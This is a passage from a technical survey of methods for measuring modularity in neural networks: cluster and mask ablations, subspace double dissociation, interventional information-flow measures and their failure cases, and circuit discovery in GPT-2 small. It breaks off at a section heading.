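In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), most of the group behind the n-cut experiments went on to ablate the clusters they found. They built one graph from the weights, as before, and another from activity, weighting the edge between two neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. They ran spectral clustering on each graph, divided every cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

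They called a group of neurons important if setting all the weights into and out of it to zero lowered the network's accuracy. They called it coherent if its neurons responded to a common feature of the input. They tested coherence in several ways, such as checking whether this ablation lowered accuracy on some classes much more than others, and searching for the image that most excites the group. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, they probably respond to related features.

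Hod and colleagues summarised the comparisons with two statistics. The Fisher statistic is $-\frac1n\sum_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is a cluster's percentile among its random counterparts, and a low percentile means the cluster is more important or more coherent. Its expected value by chance is 0.98, and a few outstanding clusters are enough to raise it. The effect measure describes the typical cluster and is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and a cluster with a value of 1.2 scores 1.5 times the mean of its random counterparts.

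These are the results for clusters from the weights of the whole network:

| Network | Importance (Fisher) | Importance (effect) | Differences between classes (effect) | Response to one image (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
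| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In all five networks, unusually many clusters were among the most important groups for their size. But in three of them, the typical cluster mattered less than a random group of neurons. The clusters weren't specialised by class, since ablating a random group affected the classes more unevenly than ablating a cluster did.

Clustering neurons by activity gave broadly similar results. The largest difference was in the VGG network on CIFAR-10, where the effect measure for the response to one image rose to between 1.33 and 1.38. But that test favours clusters based on activity, because an image that excites one neuron tends to excite others whose activations rise and fall with it.

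Redundancy could explain some of the importance. If a layer computes five quantities, each with two identical neurons, removing a random pair of neurons usually leaves at least one for every quantity. If a clustering method groups the copies together, removing a cluster removes a quantity completely, so the clusters will look more important than random groups even if the layer has no modules beyond the duplicates. Hod and colleagues raised this possibility and retrained the VGG network without dropout or $L_2$ regularisation, which should leave fewer copies. The effect measure for importance rose from 0.68 to 1.03 for clusters from weights, so redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an effect of 1.03 means that the typical cluster is only about 7 per cent more important than a random group.

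Their clearest example of specialisation came from adding two side-by-side digits, where almost every first-layer cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture. The evidence was correlation with the pixels, not ablation, so it concerns which neurons are active.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman joined two dense subnetworks that had to communicate to solve a task, and varied the number of connections between them. The subnetworks took on separate functions only when the connections were extremely sparse, and became entangled with even a moderate number. In Filan and colleagues' pruned perceptrons, at least half of an average cluster's connection weight led out of it, so those clusters probably don't have cleanly separate functions.

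### Choosing the function first

Hod and colleagues started with clusters and looked for their functions. A year earlier, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) had instead picked a function and searched for the weights that perform it.

Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and learn a mask that either keeps or removes each weight. They train the mask on examples of the chosen function and penalise it for keeping weights. The weights it keeps are the module for that function. They use a binary mask because one that could take any value could rescale weights and so change what the network computes. They mask weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights. To ablate a module, they invert its mask, which removes the module's weights and keeps all the others.

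In one experiment, networks had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A programmer would write one adder and use it twice. The networks learned two. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing would score 1:

| Ablated module | Feedforward: $a+b$ | Feedforward: $c+d$ | Recurrent: $a+b$ | Recurrent: $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
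| Module for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Module for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

This is a clear double dissociation between two instances of the same function. So double dissociation shows that two functions use separate machinery, but not that the machinery does different things. Under a definition of modularity that relies on this test, two copies of the same machinery will count as two modules.

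When the networks had to add or multiply two numbers using the same inputs and outputs for both operations, the addition and multiplication modules shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that whether two functions share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

They also found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that seemed to serve a single class. For example, they trained a mask on every class except aeroplanes, then tested the remaining network on all ten. Accuracy dropped sharply for aeroplanes, which the network now often misclassified as birds or ships, and only slightly for the other classes. This seems to conflict with the finding that clusters of neurons aren't specialised by class, but the difference may arise because weights are finer units than neurons and this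 search targeted a chosen class. Training without aeroplanes also favours masks that stop the network from ever answering "aeroplane", because that answer is always wrong on those data. Some of the removed weights may therefore have also been useful for other classes.

Which module a researcher finds also depends on the examples used to train the mask. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, using every kind of command. They then trained masks on examples in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, which the original networks had handled. In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for producing a jump.

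### Modules as subspaces

Clusters and masks both assume that the boundaries between modules run between neurons or between weights. Saha and colleagues drop this assumption. They take the activations $h$ at one place in a network, a list of $D$ numbers, and apply a matrix $Q$ to get new coordinates, which they divide into three blocks:

$$Qh=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}})$$

The block $z_A$ should serve function A and $z_B$ function B. The residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. There are three levels of modularity, depending on which matrices they allow:

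- At the unit level, $Q$ is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. Each module is a group of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, $Q$ is a rotation ($Q^{\top}Q=I$), so modules are subspaces at right angles to each other.
- At the linear level, $Q$ is any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the largest factor by which $Q$ stretches any direction, divided by the smallest.

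Each level includes the one before it. The linear level can also separate functions that no rotation can. For example, suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $a+b$, where $a$ identifies a shape and $b$ a colour. Only the difference between the activations gives $b$ alone, and the combination at right angles to it is their sum, $2a+b$, which mixes the two. A rotation therefore can't separate $a$ from $b$. But a linear map that keeps the first activation and subtracts it from the second gives exactly $a$ and $b$. Its condition number is about 2.6.

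To ablate function A, Saha and colleagues apply $Q$, set $z_A$ to zero and map back with $Q^{-1}$. In recurrent networks, they do this at every time step, then measure how accurately the network performs each task.

They learn $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, which try to produce each task's correct answers from its own block. Training minimises

$$E_A\big(f_A(z_A)\big)+E_B\big(f_B(z_B)\big)+\lambda R(Q),$$

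where $E_A$ and $E_B$ measure how wrong the readouts are on the two tasks, and the last term keeps $Q$ within its level. This objective rewards each block for holding enough information for its own task, and doesn't directly penalise it for holding information about the other. The ablation test therefore measures something that the training doesn't directly optimise. It isn't fully independent, because every 100 rounds they also estimate how much accuracy each task would lose when they ablate its own block, and they keep the version of $Q$ with the highest total. The final tests use new trials.

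Their double-dissociation index combines four accuracy drops:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\;\min(\text{own}_A,\text{own}_B)-\max(\text{other}_A,\text{other}_B)\big)$$

Here $\text{own}_A$ is the drop on task A when they ablate its own block, and $\text{other}_A$ is the drop on task A when they ablate the block for task B. The index compares the smaller intended drop with the larger unintended one. In the task with motion and colour, average accuracy starts at 0.872 for both judgements:

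| Ablated block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones are 0.026 and 0.036, so the index for these averages is $0.314-0.036$, or 0.278. A network that starts at 0.872 accuracy and ends up guessing between two answers loses only 0.372, well short of the 1 that Saha and colleagues describe as a perfect dissociation. Relative to that ceiling, 0.278 is a strong result. Because the ceiling depends on the chance level, index values from tasks with different chance levels aren't directly comparable.

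Only the linear level produced this result. Groups of neurons and rotated subspaces scored near zero at every block size Saha and colleagues tried.

The networks trained on eleven tasks are the more important case, because earlier neuroscientists had disagreed about whether they are modular. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smoothed version of ReLU, and some with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. For each neuron they measured how much its activity varied during each task. By this measure, 74 per cent of neurons in softplus networks specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in tanh networks. They then ablated:

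| Modules | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In softplus networks, a neuron's activity is a good guide to its function, and groups of neurons already dissociate well. In tanh networks, nearly a third of the neurons look specialised from their activity, but ablating them harms the other task at least as much as the one they appear to serve. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raises the index only to 0.08. The rotated subspaces are still good evidence that these networks are modular for this pair of tasks.

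The exact values are less certain. Softplus networks score 0.70 for linear maps and 0.73 for rotations, but every rotation is also an allowed linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The search must therefore have missed better linear maps. The linear results in the table also seem to be best cases rather than typical ones, because they match the appendix's highest values, 0.704 and 0.472, over all the block sizes and condition-number limits that Saha and colleagues tried.

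### Pictures and sentences

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues write that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But in their main experiments on these models, they tested which images or sentences lie close together in each subspace, and didn't ablate anything.

For vision, they repainted 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings. They trained $Q$ to bring versions of the same photograph together in the content block, and different photographs in the same style together in the style block. For block A, the loss is

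$$\mathcal L_A=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i),z_A(x_{A,i}^+))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_A(x_i),z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\right)},$$

where $x_{A,i}^+$ matches image $x_i$ on A and differs on B, the $x_j^-$ are other images, sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. A second loss does the same for block B.

The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. In the table below, the style ratio is how many of an image's 99 nearest neighbours share its style in the style block, divided by how many do in the content block. The content ratio is the reverse. The last two columns use only the single nearest neighbour, and give the share of matches that a block loses when we replace it with the wrong one. The model is Swin-Base, a transformer for images, and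 the activations come from its second-to-last layer:

| Allowed map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Style, nearest neighbour | Content, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Bounded invertible | 16.08 | 5.26 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Groups of neurons hardly separate content from style, while the linear map separates them well, judged by the ratios. But with a content score of 0.31, the nearest neighbour in the style block still shows the same scene 69 per cent as often as in the content block, so a good deal of content is left in the style block. Most other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNets even the linear map barely separated the two. ResNet-50, for example, had ratios of about 1.17 for both.

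The language experiments used paraphrases to test meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words to test syntax. In the language model Pythia 410M, the nearest-neighbour score for syntax was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. For meaning, the scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. The meaning scores are less impressive than they look because paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge. Shared words can't explain the syntax scores, since sentences with the same template had very few words in common.

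Retrieval shows what information a subspace holds, but not whether the network uses it. The motion direction at the start of this section held the motion evidence, yet the network hardly used it. Establishing a double dissociation in a vision model would require removing the content block and checking that the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures. Saha and colleagues call this a natural next step.

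Retrieval also depends on scale in a way that ablation doesn't. Suppose the two coordinates of a style block are $s$, which identifies the style, and $c/100$, where $c$ identifies the content. Nearest neighbours will match on style, because differences in $c$ are too small to matter, but anyone can recover $c$ by multiplying by 100. Ablation is unaffected by such rescaling. If $D$ is the matrix that sets a block to zero and $M$ is any invertible matrix that acts within blocks without mixing them, then $DM=MD$ and

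$$(MQ)^{-1}D(MQ)=Q^{-1}M^{-1}DMQ=Q^{-1}DQ,$$

so the ablated activations are the same. Limiting the condition number restricts how far a map can exploit scale, but some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Rotations can't rescale anything, so their ratios of 7.23 and 2.56 are safer evidence of separation than the larger ones.

### Whether the map creates the separation

A flexible enough map could make almost anything look separable, especially when researchers train it to separate two named functions. The same risk applies to masks, since a network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ subnetworks to search. Saha and colleagues address it with several control experiments.

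The first pairs of tasks tested had overlapping computations. In one pair, the network compared two stimuli either with or without a delay between them. In another, it made the same comparison either with or without irrelevant stimuli to ignore. Even with the best settings for each pair, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks, so training a flexible map on two named tasks doesn't always separate them.

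On the motion and colour task, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261 over ten networks. Random maps that stretch space by the same factors in random directions averaged 0.0009, and maps retrained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. No random or shuffled map scored as high as the learned map for the same network. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base also reduced its scores to chance.

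In another control, they tried to separate the content of an image from its category, using handwritten digits in 100 styles. This should fail, because identifying the exact image also identifies the digit. The nearest-neighbour score for category was −0.08, meaning that nearest neighbours in the content block shared a category more often than those in the category block. When they separated content from style in the same images, the style score was 0.57.

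These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the dissociations, but none of them fully tests whether a trained map can find real information about two functions and separate computations that the network had mixed. The random map is untrained, and shuffling the answers removes the information a trained map could find. Overlapping tasks come closer, but they might fail to separate in any network because they share their main computation. A harder test would take a network built to compute two unrelated functions with the same components, and check whether the method still reports two modules that the network doesn't have.

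The controls also vary the maps, labels and tasks, but they always use trained networks. Content and style might be partly separable in an untrained network, or even in the pixels, in which case the separation would be a property of the images and owe little to training. Lange and colleagues ran their analysis on 500 untrained networks and found that some of the patterns they saw, including most of the agreement among downstream scores, were present before any training.

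### Two functions at a time

Even if the dissociations are real, they don't provide a partition of the network, because the method starts with two functions and finds a separate map for each pair. Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. The subspace that serves a task may differ from one pair to another, and no result so far shows that the subspaces would fit together into a single division of the hidden state. Saha and colleagues list decompositions into more than two functions as an open question.

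In the motion and colour task, 15 dimensions for each judgement were enough for a strong dissociation, which left 226 of the 256 dimensions in the residual. The ablation table shows that removing the residual lowered accuracy on both judgements by about 0.15. Saha and colleagues interpret this as information that the two judgements share or hold redundantly. The residual could equally contain a module that both judgements rely on, such as one that processes the signal for which judgement to make. A search for two functions would not necessarily separate that module from the rest of the residual.

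Researchers also choose which functions to test. "Content" and "style" are categories that people find natural, but a network could have modules that correspond to neither. A method that tests only named functions will miss such modules, while one that doesn't use named functions, like spectral clustering, may find groups whose purpose nobody can identify. If two named functions fail to dissociate, the network may have no modules, or it may divide its work into different functions.

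The index measures how outputs depend on parts, while the 2022 definition concerns how much the parts communicate. Two subspaces could score well even if they exchange a lot of information, as long as that information makes little difference to accuracy on the chosen tasks. One could measure that exchange in a recurrent network, where each subspace feeds into the next time step. For the vision and language models, however, each map covers only one layer, so a content subspace divides the activations at that layer and is not a component that runs through the network.

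## Interventions that measure the information passed between parts

McDougall's group wanted to measure the communication between parts directly, in bits. Counting the numbers that travel along the connections doesn't work, because all neurons with the same number of incoming connections would get the same count, regardless of what they compute from their inputs.

Mutual information, which Wentworth used in his radio example, is a better starting point. For the activations of two parts, B and C, one can write it with conditional probabilities:

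$$I(B;C)=\sum_b P(b)\sum_c P(c\mid b)\log_2\frac{P(c\mid b)}{P(c)}.$$

Suppose B takes each whole number from 1 to 10 equally often, and C is a neuron that is on only when B is above 5. C is on half the time, so knowing B removes one bit of uncertainty about C, and this reduction is their mutual information. If C is instead on whenever B is above 1, it is on nine times out of ten, and the mutual information falls to 0.469 bits because C's state is easier to guess without knowing B. C receives the same ten numbers from B in both cases. Real activations are continuous, so McDougall's group planned to sort them into about ten ranges and count how many fall in each.

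### Shared information without exchange

Two parts can have high mutual information without communicating. McDougall's group imagined a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. In a simplified version, half of the pictures contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and nine out of ten contain either both or neither. The network has two unconnected tracks, one that detects whether there is a duck and one that detects whether there is a shadow. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits, all of which comes from the pictures, because ducks cast shadows.

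Subtracting whatever the input explains does not solve the problem. The conditional mutual information $I(B;C\mid A)$ measures how much information B and C still share once we know the input A. It is correctly zero for the ducks and shadows, but it is also zero for every ordinary network. The input determines every activation, so once we know A, knowing B adds no information about C.

McDougall's group gave an example where this answer is clearly wrong. A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to A. C uses B's result, even though A determines that result. Similarly, someone who gives you the prime factors of a twelve-digit number has told you something, although the number already determines its factors.

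A milder subtraction avoids this problem. The metric in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) is the amount a neuron's activity reveals about one property of the data after allowing for the other properties, divided by the most it could reveal. In the example, the shadow track would score 0 for ducks and the duck track would score 1. But the metric measures what a neuron represents, not what one part sends to another, and researchers have to list the properties first. A second version counts only information that a linear readout could extract. This captures part of the point about prime factors, since information is of little use to a part of the network that cannot decode it.

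### Overwriting B's signals

McDougall's group decided to make B's signal uncertain by changing it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the training data and record how often each pattern of activations occurs in B and in C.
2. Run it on the same data again, but overwrite B's activations each time with a pattern drawn from B's recorded distribution, independently of the input.
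3. Record how C responds to each pattern.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for such interventions. $P(c\mid b)$ is the probability of $c$ on those inputs that happen to produce $b$, while $P(c\mid do(b))$ is its probability when an experimenter sets B to $b$. The group put the second into the formula for mutual information:

$$I_{2022}(B\to C)=\sum_b P(b)\sum_c P(c\mid do(b))\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{P(c)}$$

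Overwriting the duck track does not affect the shadow track, so $P(c\mid do(b))$ equals $P(c)$. Every logarithm is then zero, and the formula correctly gives 0 bits.

Drawing from B's usual distribution assumes that C contains information about how often B sends each signal, but not about which signal a given input will cause. The group was least certain about this choice. The formula came from intuition, and they had no proof that it was right. It gave the right answers in a thought experiment with coin tosses, but they had not yet tried it on anything more complicated.

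### Three bits that break the formula

This example is original to this report, not taken from the 2022 post. A is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. B copies A, and C is A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Without intervention, A and B always match, so C is always 0. How much information does B pass to C?

| Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | 0 |
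| 2022 formula, with C's normal distribution in the denominator | infinite |
| Same formula, with C's distribution under intervention in the denominator | 0 |
| Hold A fixed, vary B, and average over A | 1 |

If we set B to either value while A stays random, $P(C=1\mid do(b))$ is 1/2. The 2022 formula divides by $P(C=1)$, which is zero without the intervention. Using C's distribution under the intervention makes the denominator 1/2, but the result is then 0 bits, because C has the same distribution whichever value we give B. The dependence appears only when we hold A fixed. B then determines C completely, since C equals B if A is 0 and is the opposite of B if A is 1.

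The formula can also give an infinite result in cases other than XOR. In the group's arithmetic example, suppose A is either 3 or 6. B is then 1 or 2, and C is 4 or 8. Setting B to 2 when A is 3 makes C equal 5, which never happens normally, so the result is infinite. Sorting activations into wide ranges can hide the problem when C is a single number. But if C has 20 neurons with ten ranges each, it has $10^{20}$ possible patterns. A training set of 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 of them, so an intervention is likely to produce a new one.

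For the XOR example, 1 bit is a better answer than 0 bits. People want modules that they can change or remove separately, and B and C clearly fail this test, because switching B off turns C into a copy of A. One could defend 0 bits because C is constant in normal running and so gains no information, but C is constant only because B's signal cancels A's.

### Two earlier measures

Researchers who study causality had already worked on this problem. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compared it to tracing water through a river by adding a dye that doesn't occur there naturally. One could likewise inject random noise into one part of a system and look for it in another. But flows of water add up and flows of information don't, so they warned that this simple probing would not reveal the flow in the undisturbed system. They used Pearl's interventions to define it:

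$$I(B\to C)=\sum_b P(b)\sum_c P(c\mid do(b))\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid do(b'))}$$

This formula differs from the 2022 one only in its denominator, which is C's distribution under the intervention. That makes it a true mutual information between the value we set and the response, so it can't exceed the uncertainty in B. It gives the 0 in the third row of the table.

Another of Ay and Polani's examples shows why recordings alone are not enough to tell whether information passes between parts. Two units start at 0 and 1, and their values swap at every time step. The recordings are identical whether each unit copies the other or inverts its own previous value. Transfer entropy, a common measure of how much one unit's past helps to predict another's future, is zero in both cases. Ay and Polani's information flow is 1 bit if the units copy each other and zero if they don't.

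They also defined a version that sets a further variable by intervention while measuring the flow. In the XOR example, setting A this way gives a flow of 0 bits from B to C, because B still copies A and therefore can't vary. Adding a neuron that receives A and passes it unchanged to C doesn't change what the network computes, but it can change the measured flow. If we fix this new neuron instead of A, B is free to vary and the flow from B to C is 1 bit.

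Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) raised the general form of this objection in *Quantifying causal influences*. They argued that the strength of B's influence on C should depend only on how C responds to its direct causes and how often those causes take each combination of values, not on how the causes influence one another.

Their own measure treats each connection as a wire. They cut the wire from B to C and feed the loose end with values drawn independently from B's usual distribution. Everything else stays as it was, including B's effect on other parts. If A stands for all of C's other direct causes, the strength of the wire is

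$$\mathfrak C_{B\to C}=\sum_{a,b,c}P(a,b,c)\log_2\frac{P(c\mid a,b)}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid a,b')}.$$

In the XOR example the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/2, so the strength is 1 bit, with or without the extra neuron. The strength can't become infinite when B has finitely many values. It averages over what happens normally, and the cut wire still delivers the normal value some of the time, so the denominator is never zero. The 2022 formula instead averages over what happens under intervention and divides by how often that happens normally, so a single outcome that never happens normally makes the result infinite.

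Modules usually have many wires between them, so a definition must specify whether to feed those wires the same random draw or independent ones. Suppose B contains two neurons that both copy A, and C is the XOR of the two. If we feed both wires the same draw, C stays at 0 and the wires have zero strength, whereas independent draws make C equally likely to be 0 or 1 and give the wires a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use independent draws. With a shared draw, the two wires together would have zero strength although each has a strength of 1 bit alone, which violates their principle that if a set of wires has zero strength, every subset should too.

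The 2022 procedure draws B's whole pattern at once, which seems better for modules. Removing both neurons in B, or replacing them with others that agree with each other, would not change C. Since B's neurons never disagree, a disagreement between them shouldn't count as communication with C. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their principles. For modularity, one could keep their way of cutting wires but feed all the wires from one module with a single draw of its activity.

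### From exchange to a modularity score

A measure of exchange does not yet say how modular a network is. McDougall's group suggested measuring the exchange for every way of dividing the network in two, taking the partition with the least exchange as the modules, and computing

$$\text{modularity}=\frac{\text{average exchange over partitions}}{\text{minimum exchange over partitions}}.$$

For example, there are three ways to split four neurons into pairs. If they give exchanges of 1, 4 and 4 bits, the average and the score are both 3. If every partition gives the same exchange, the score is 1, which fits the group's description of the least modular network.

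At the other extreme, two separate subnetworks exchange nothing, so the score of a perfectly modular network involves division by zero. Dividing the minimum by the average instead would give such a network a score of 0, with lower scores meaning more modular. But a network in which one neuron never fires would get the same score. That neuron neither sends nor receives any information, so separating it from the rest gives a minimum of zero, however much information the other neurons exchange.

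The group expected small modules to send little information and planned to weight the partitions to compensate, but didn't say how. Weighting can't fix the case of the silent neuron, because zero times any weight is still zero. Before scoring, one could remove neurons that never fire, but a neuron that fires once in a million inputs would still make the minimum tiny. Requiring modules to be similar in size would prevent this, but would miss real modules that are small.

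It is also unclear how to measure exchange when modules extend over several layers. Suppose B has neurons in the first and third layers and C has one in the second. B's first neuron sends a bit to C, which passes it back to B's neuron in the third layer. Measuring from B to C gives 1 bit, and measuring from C to B gives another, for a total of 2 bits, although it is the same bit both times. The total should be 1 if the measure is meant to count distinct information, or 2 if it is meant to count traffic. Overwriting all of B at once also prevents C from affecting B, so a single intervention can't measure exchange in both directions. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes how other researchers extended Janzing's measure to indirect influence and influence along particular paths, which might help here. It also cautions that Janzing's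 measure was not meant to express how much one variable contributes to another.

With 60,000 training images, the procedure would take 3.6 billion runs of the network for a single partition, because it combines every pattern recorded in B with every image. McDougall's group proposed sampling partitions to estimate the average and using a genetic algorithm to look for the minimum. They also hoped to guide most of the search with a score that takes less computation, such as one based on weights or on the Hessian (the network's second derivatives), an approach related to the one that Bushnaq and colleagues later proposed. They had reason to be careful about substitutes, since in their early work a score based on weights and one based on derivatives could lead to opposite conclusions about whether a network was modular.

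### Tests of related measures

The closest published tests use related measures. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set the neurons in one layer to independent, uniformly random values and measured the mutual information between that layer and the next. They call this the effective information. Unlike the 2022 proposal, it needs no dataset, because the random values replace the neurons' usual activity.

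Effective information supports the case against relying on raw weights. For a single connection to a sigmoid neuron, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, effective information is highest at a weight of about 2.7. It falls at larger weights because the neuron's output is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs. A score based on weights would rate a connection with a weight of 20 as much more important than one with a weight of 2.7, although it passes on less information.

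The measurements took a lot of computation even for tiny networks. Mattsson and colleagues shrank MNIST images to 5 by 5 pixels, dropped half of the digits and used hidden layers of six neurons, but still needed ten million samples of noise for each measurement. They considered searching through partitions impractical for all but small systems, so they added up the mutual information between individual pairs of neurons instead. This shortcut misses joint effects, such as the XOR of two random inputs, which neither input predicts by itself. They tracked how effective information changes during training, but didn't test whether it can find modules.

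Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, did test a measure on a network with known modules. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons, to recognise one digit each, then combined them into a network with 20 hidden neurons. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same size on all ten digits. Their measure, relay information, is the information about a digit that passes from the input to the output through a chosen group of hidden neurons, conditional on the states of the other hidden neurons. It involves no intervention, and it isn't forced to zero as a measure conditioned on the input would be, because it conditions on other neurons and uses the digit's label in place of the full image.

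The search for groups started with all 20 neurons and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal reduced relay information least. This took about 30 seconds, compared with 24 hours to check every possible group, and fewer than 0.9 per cent of groups carried more information than the ones the search found. In the assembled network, the method recovered the pairs of neurons, apart from some noise. In the ordinary network, information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and any modules would have overlapped heavily.

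Hintze and Adami then switched off groups of neurons to check the results. In a regression that also controlled for group size, relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in the damage for the assembled network and at least 45 per cent for the ordinary one. A measure of modularity needs this kind of independent check, and the assembled network shows that the method can find modules when they exist. But the hidden neurons in both networks form a single layer, with no connections between them, so they cannot exchange information. The experiment therefore tested whether relay information can identify which neurons serve which digit, but not whether it can measure communication between modules.

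### Combinations that never occur

Every version of the intervention puts the network into unusual states. The input determines B's activations, so changing them while keeping the input fixed creates a combination that the network doesn't produce by itself, even if the new activations are normal for B.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activations outside their natural distribution. This can happen when two directions in a network's activations normally vary together and a researcher replaces only one of them. This shift may be harmless, or it may activate mechanisms that the network doesn't otherwise use.

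The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to detect such cases. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations on ordinary inputs, and flags an altered activation $a$ if

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}>2.$$

This is roughly a distance in standard deviations. The library labels a flagged change harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference under study, and pernicious otherwise.

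This check would not help much with measuring the information exchanged between parts. In the XOR example, B's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so either value of B has a distance of 1 and passes, even though the combination of A and B never occurs. The default threshold also suits only components with few dimensions. For a Gaussian with 100 dimensions, an ordinary activation lies about 10 units from the mean, so the library would flag nearly all ordinary activations. If an unusual state counts as pernicious because it has a large effect, the rule will also tend to reject the interventions that reveal a dependence.

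An example from Ay and Polani shows how much the measured flow can depend on states that never occur in normal running. Two units, X and Y, copy the same random bit, and a third unit, Z, receives both. In one system, Z always copies X. In another, Z copies X when X and Y agree and is random when they differ. The two systems behave identically in normal running because X and Y always agree. If we set Y by intervention, X and Y can differ, and the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second.

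A network isn't directly trained to respond sensibly to combinations of signals it never encounters, so part of any measured exchange of information may be accidental. This is a serious flaw for someone who only wants to describe how the network normally works. It matters less to someone who plans to edit or replace a module, because the changed module will send signals the original wouldn't have sent, and the rest of the network will have to respond to them.

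## Circuits and their dependence on a task

When researchers intervene on a language model, they are usually trying to find a circuit, the part of the network that produces one chosen behaviour, rather than to measure the information two parts exchange.

A transformer language model predicts the next word of a text. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between words, and an MLP block, a small perceptron that processes each word's activations separately. Heads and blocks read from a running total of activations and add their outputs to it, so any component can directly influence any later one. Researchers draw the network as a graph with an edge for each such pair. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its graph has about 32,500 edges.

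### How researchers find a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". A typical search for the circuit behind such a behaviour has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a score. The usual score for IOI is the logit difference. A logit is the number a network gives to each possible next word before it calculates probabilities, and the score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.
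2. Write contrasting prompts that have the same structure but lack the information the task needs. For IOI, these contain three different names, so none of them is the right answer.
3. Run the network on an original prompt, but replace one component's activation, or the signal along one edge, with its value from the contrasting prompts. If the score hardly changes, discard that component or edge.
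4. Replace everything outside the remaining circuit at once, and check that the network still performs the task.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. One class, the "name movers", copies the answer to the end of the sentence. Their tests supported this explanation of the circuit but also pointed to gaps in it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the third step. Its algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. Later methods estimate the effects of all edges at once from gradients, or train a mask over the edges, much as Csordás and colleagues trained one over weights.

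### How a circuit differs from a module

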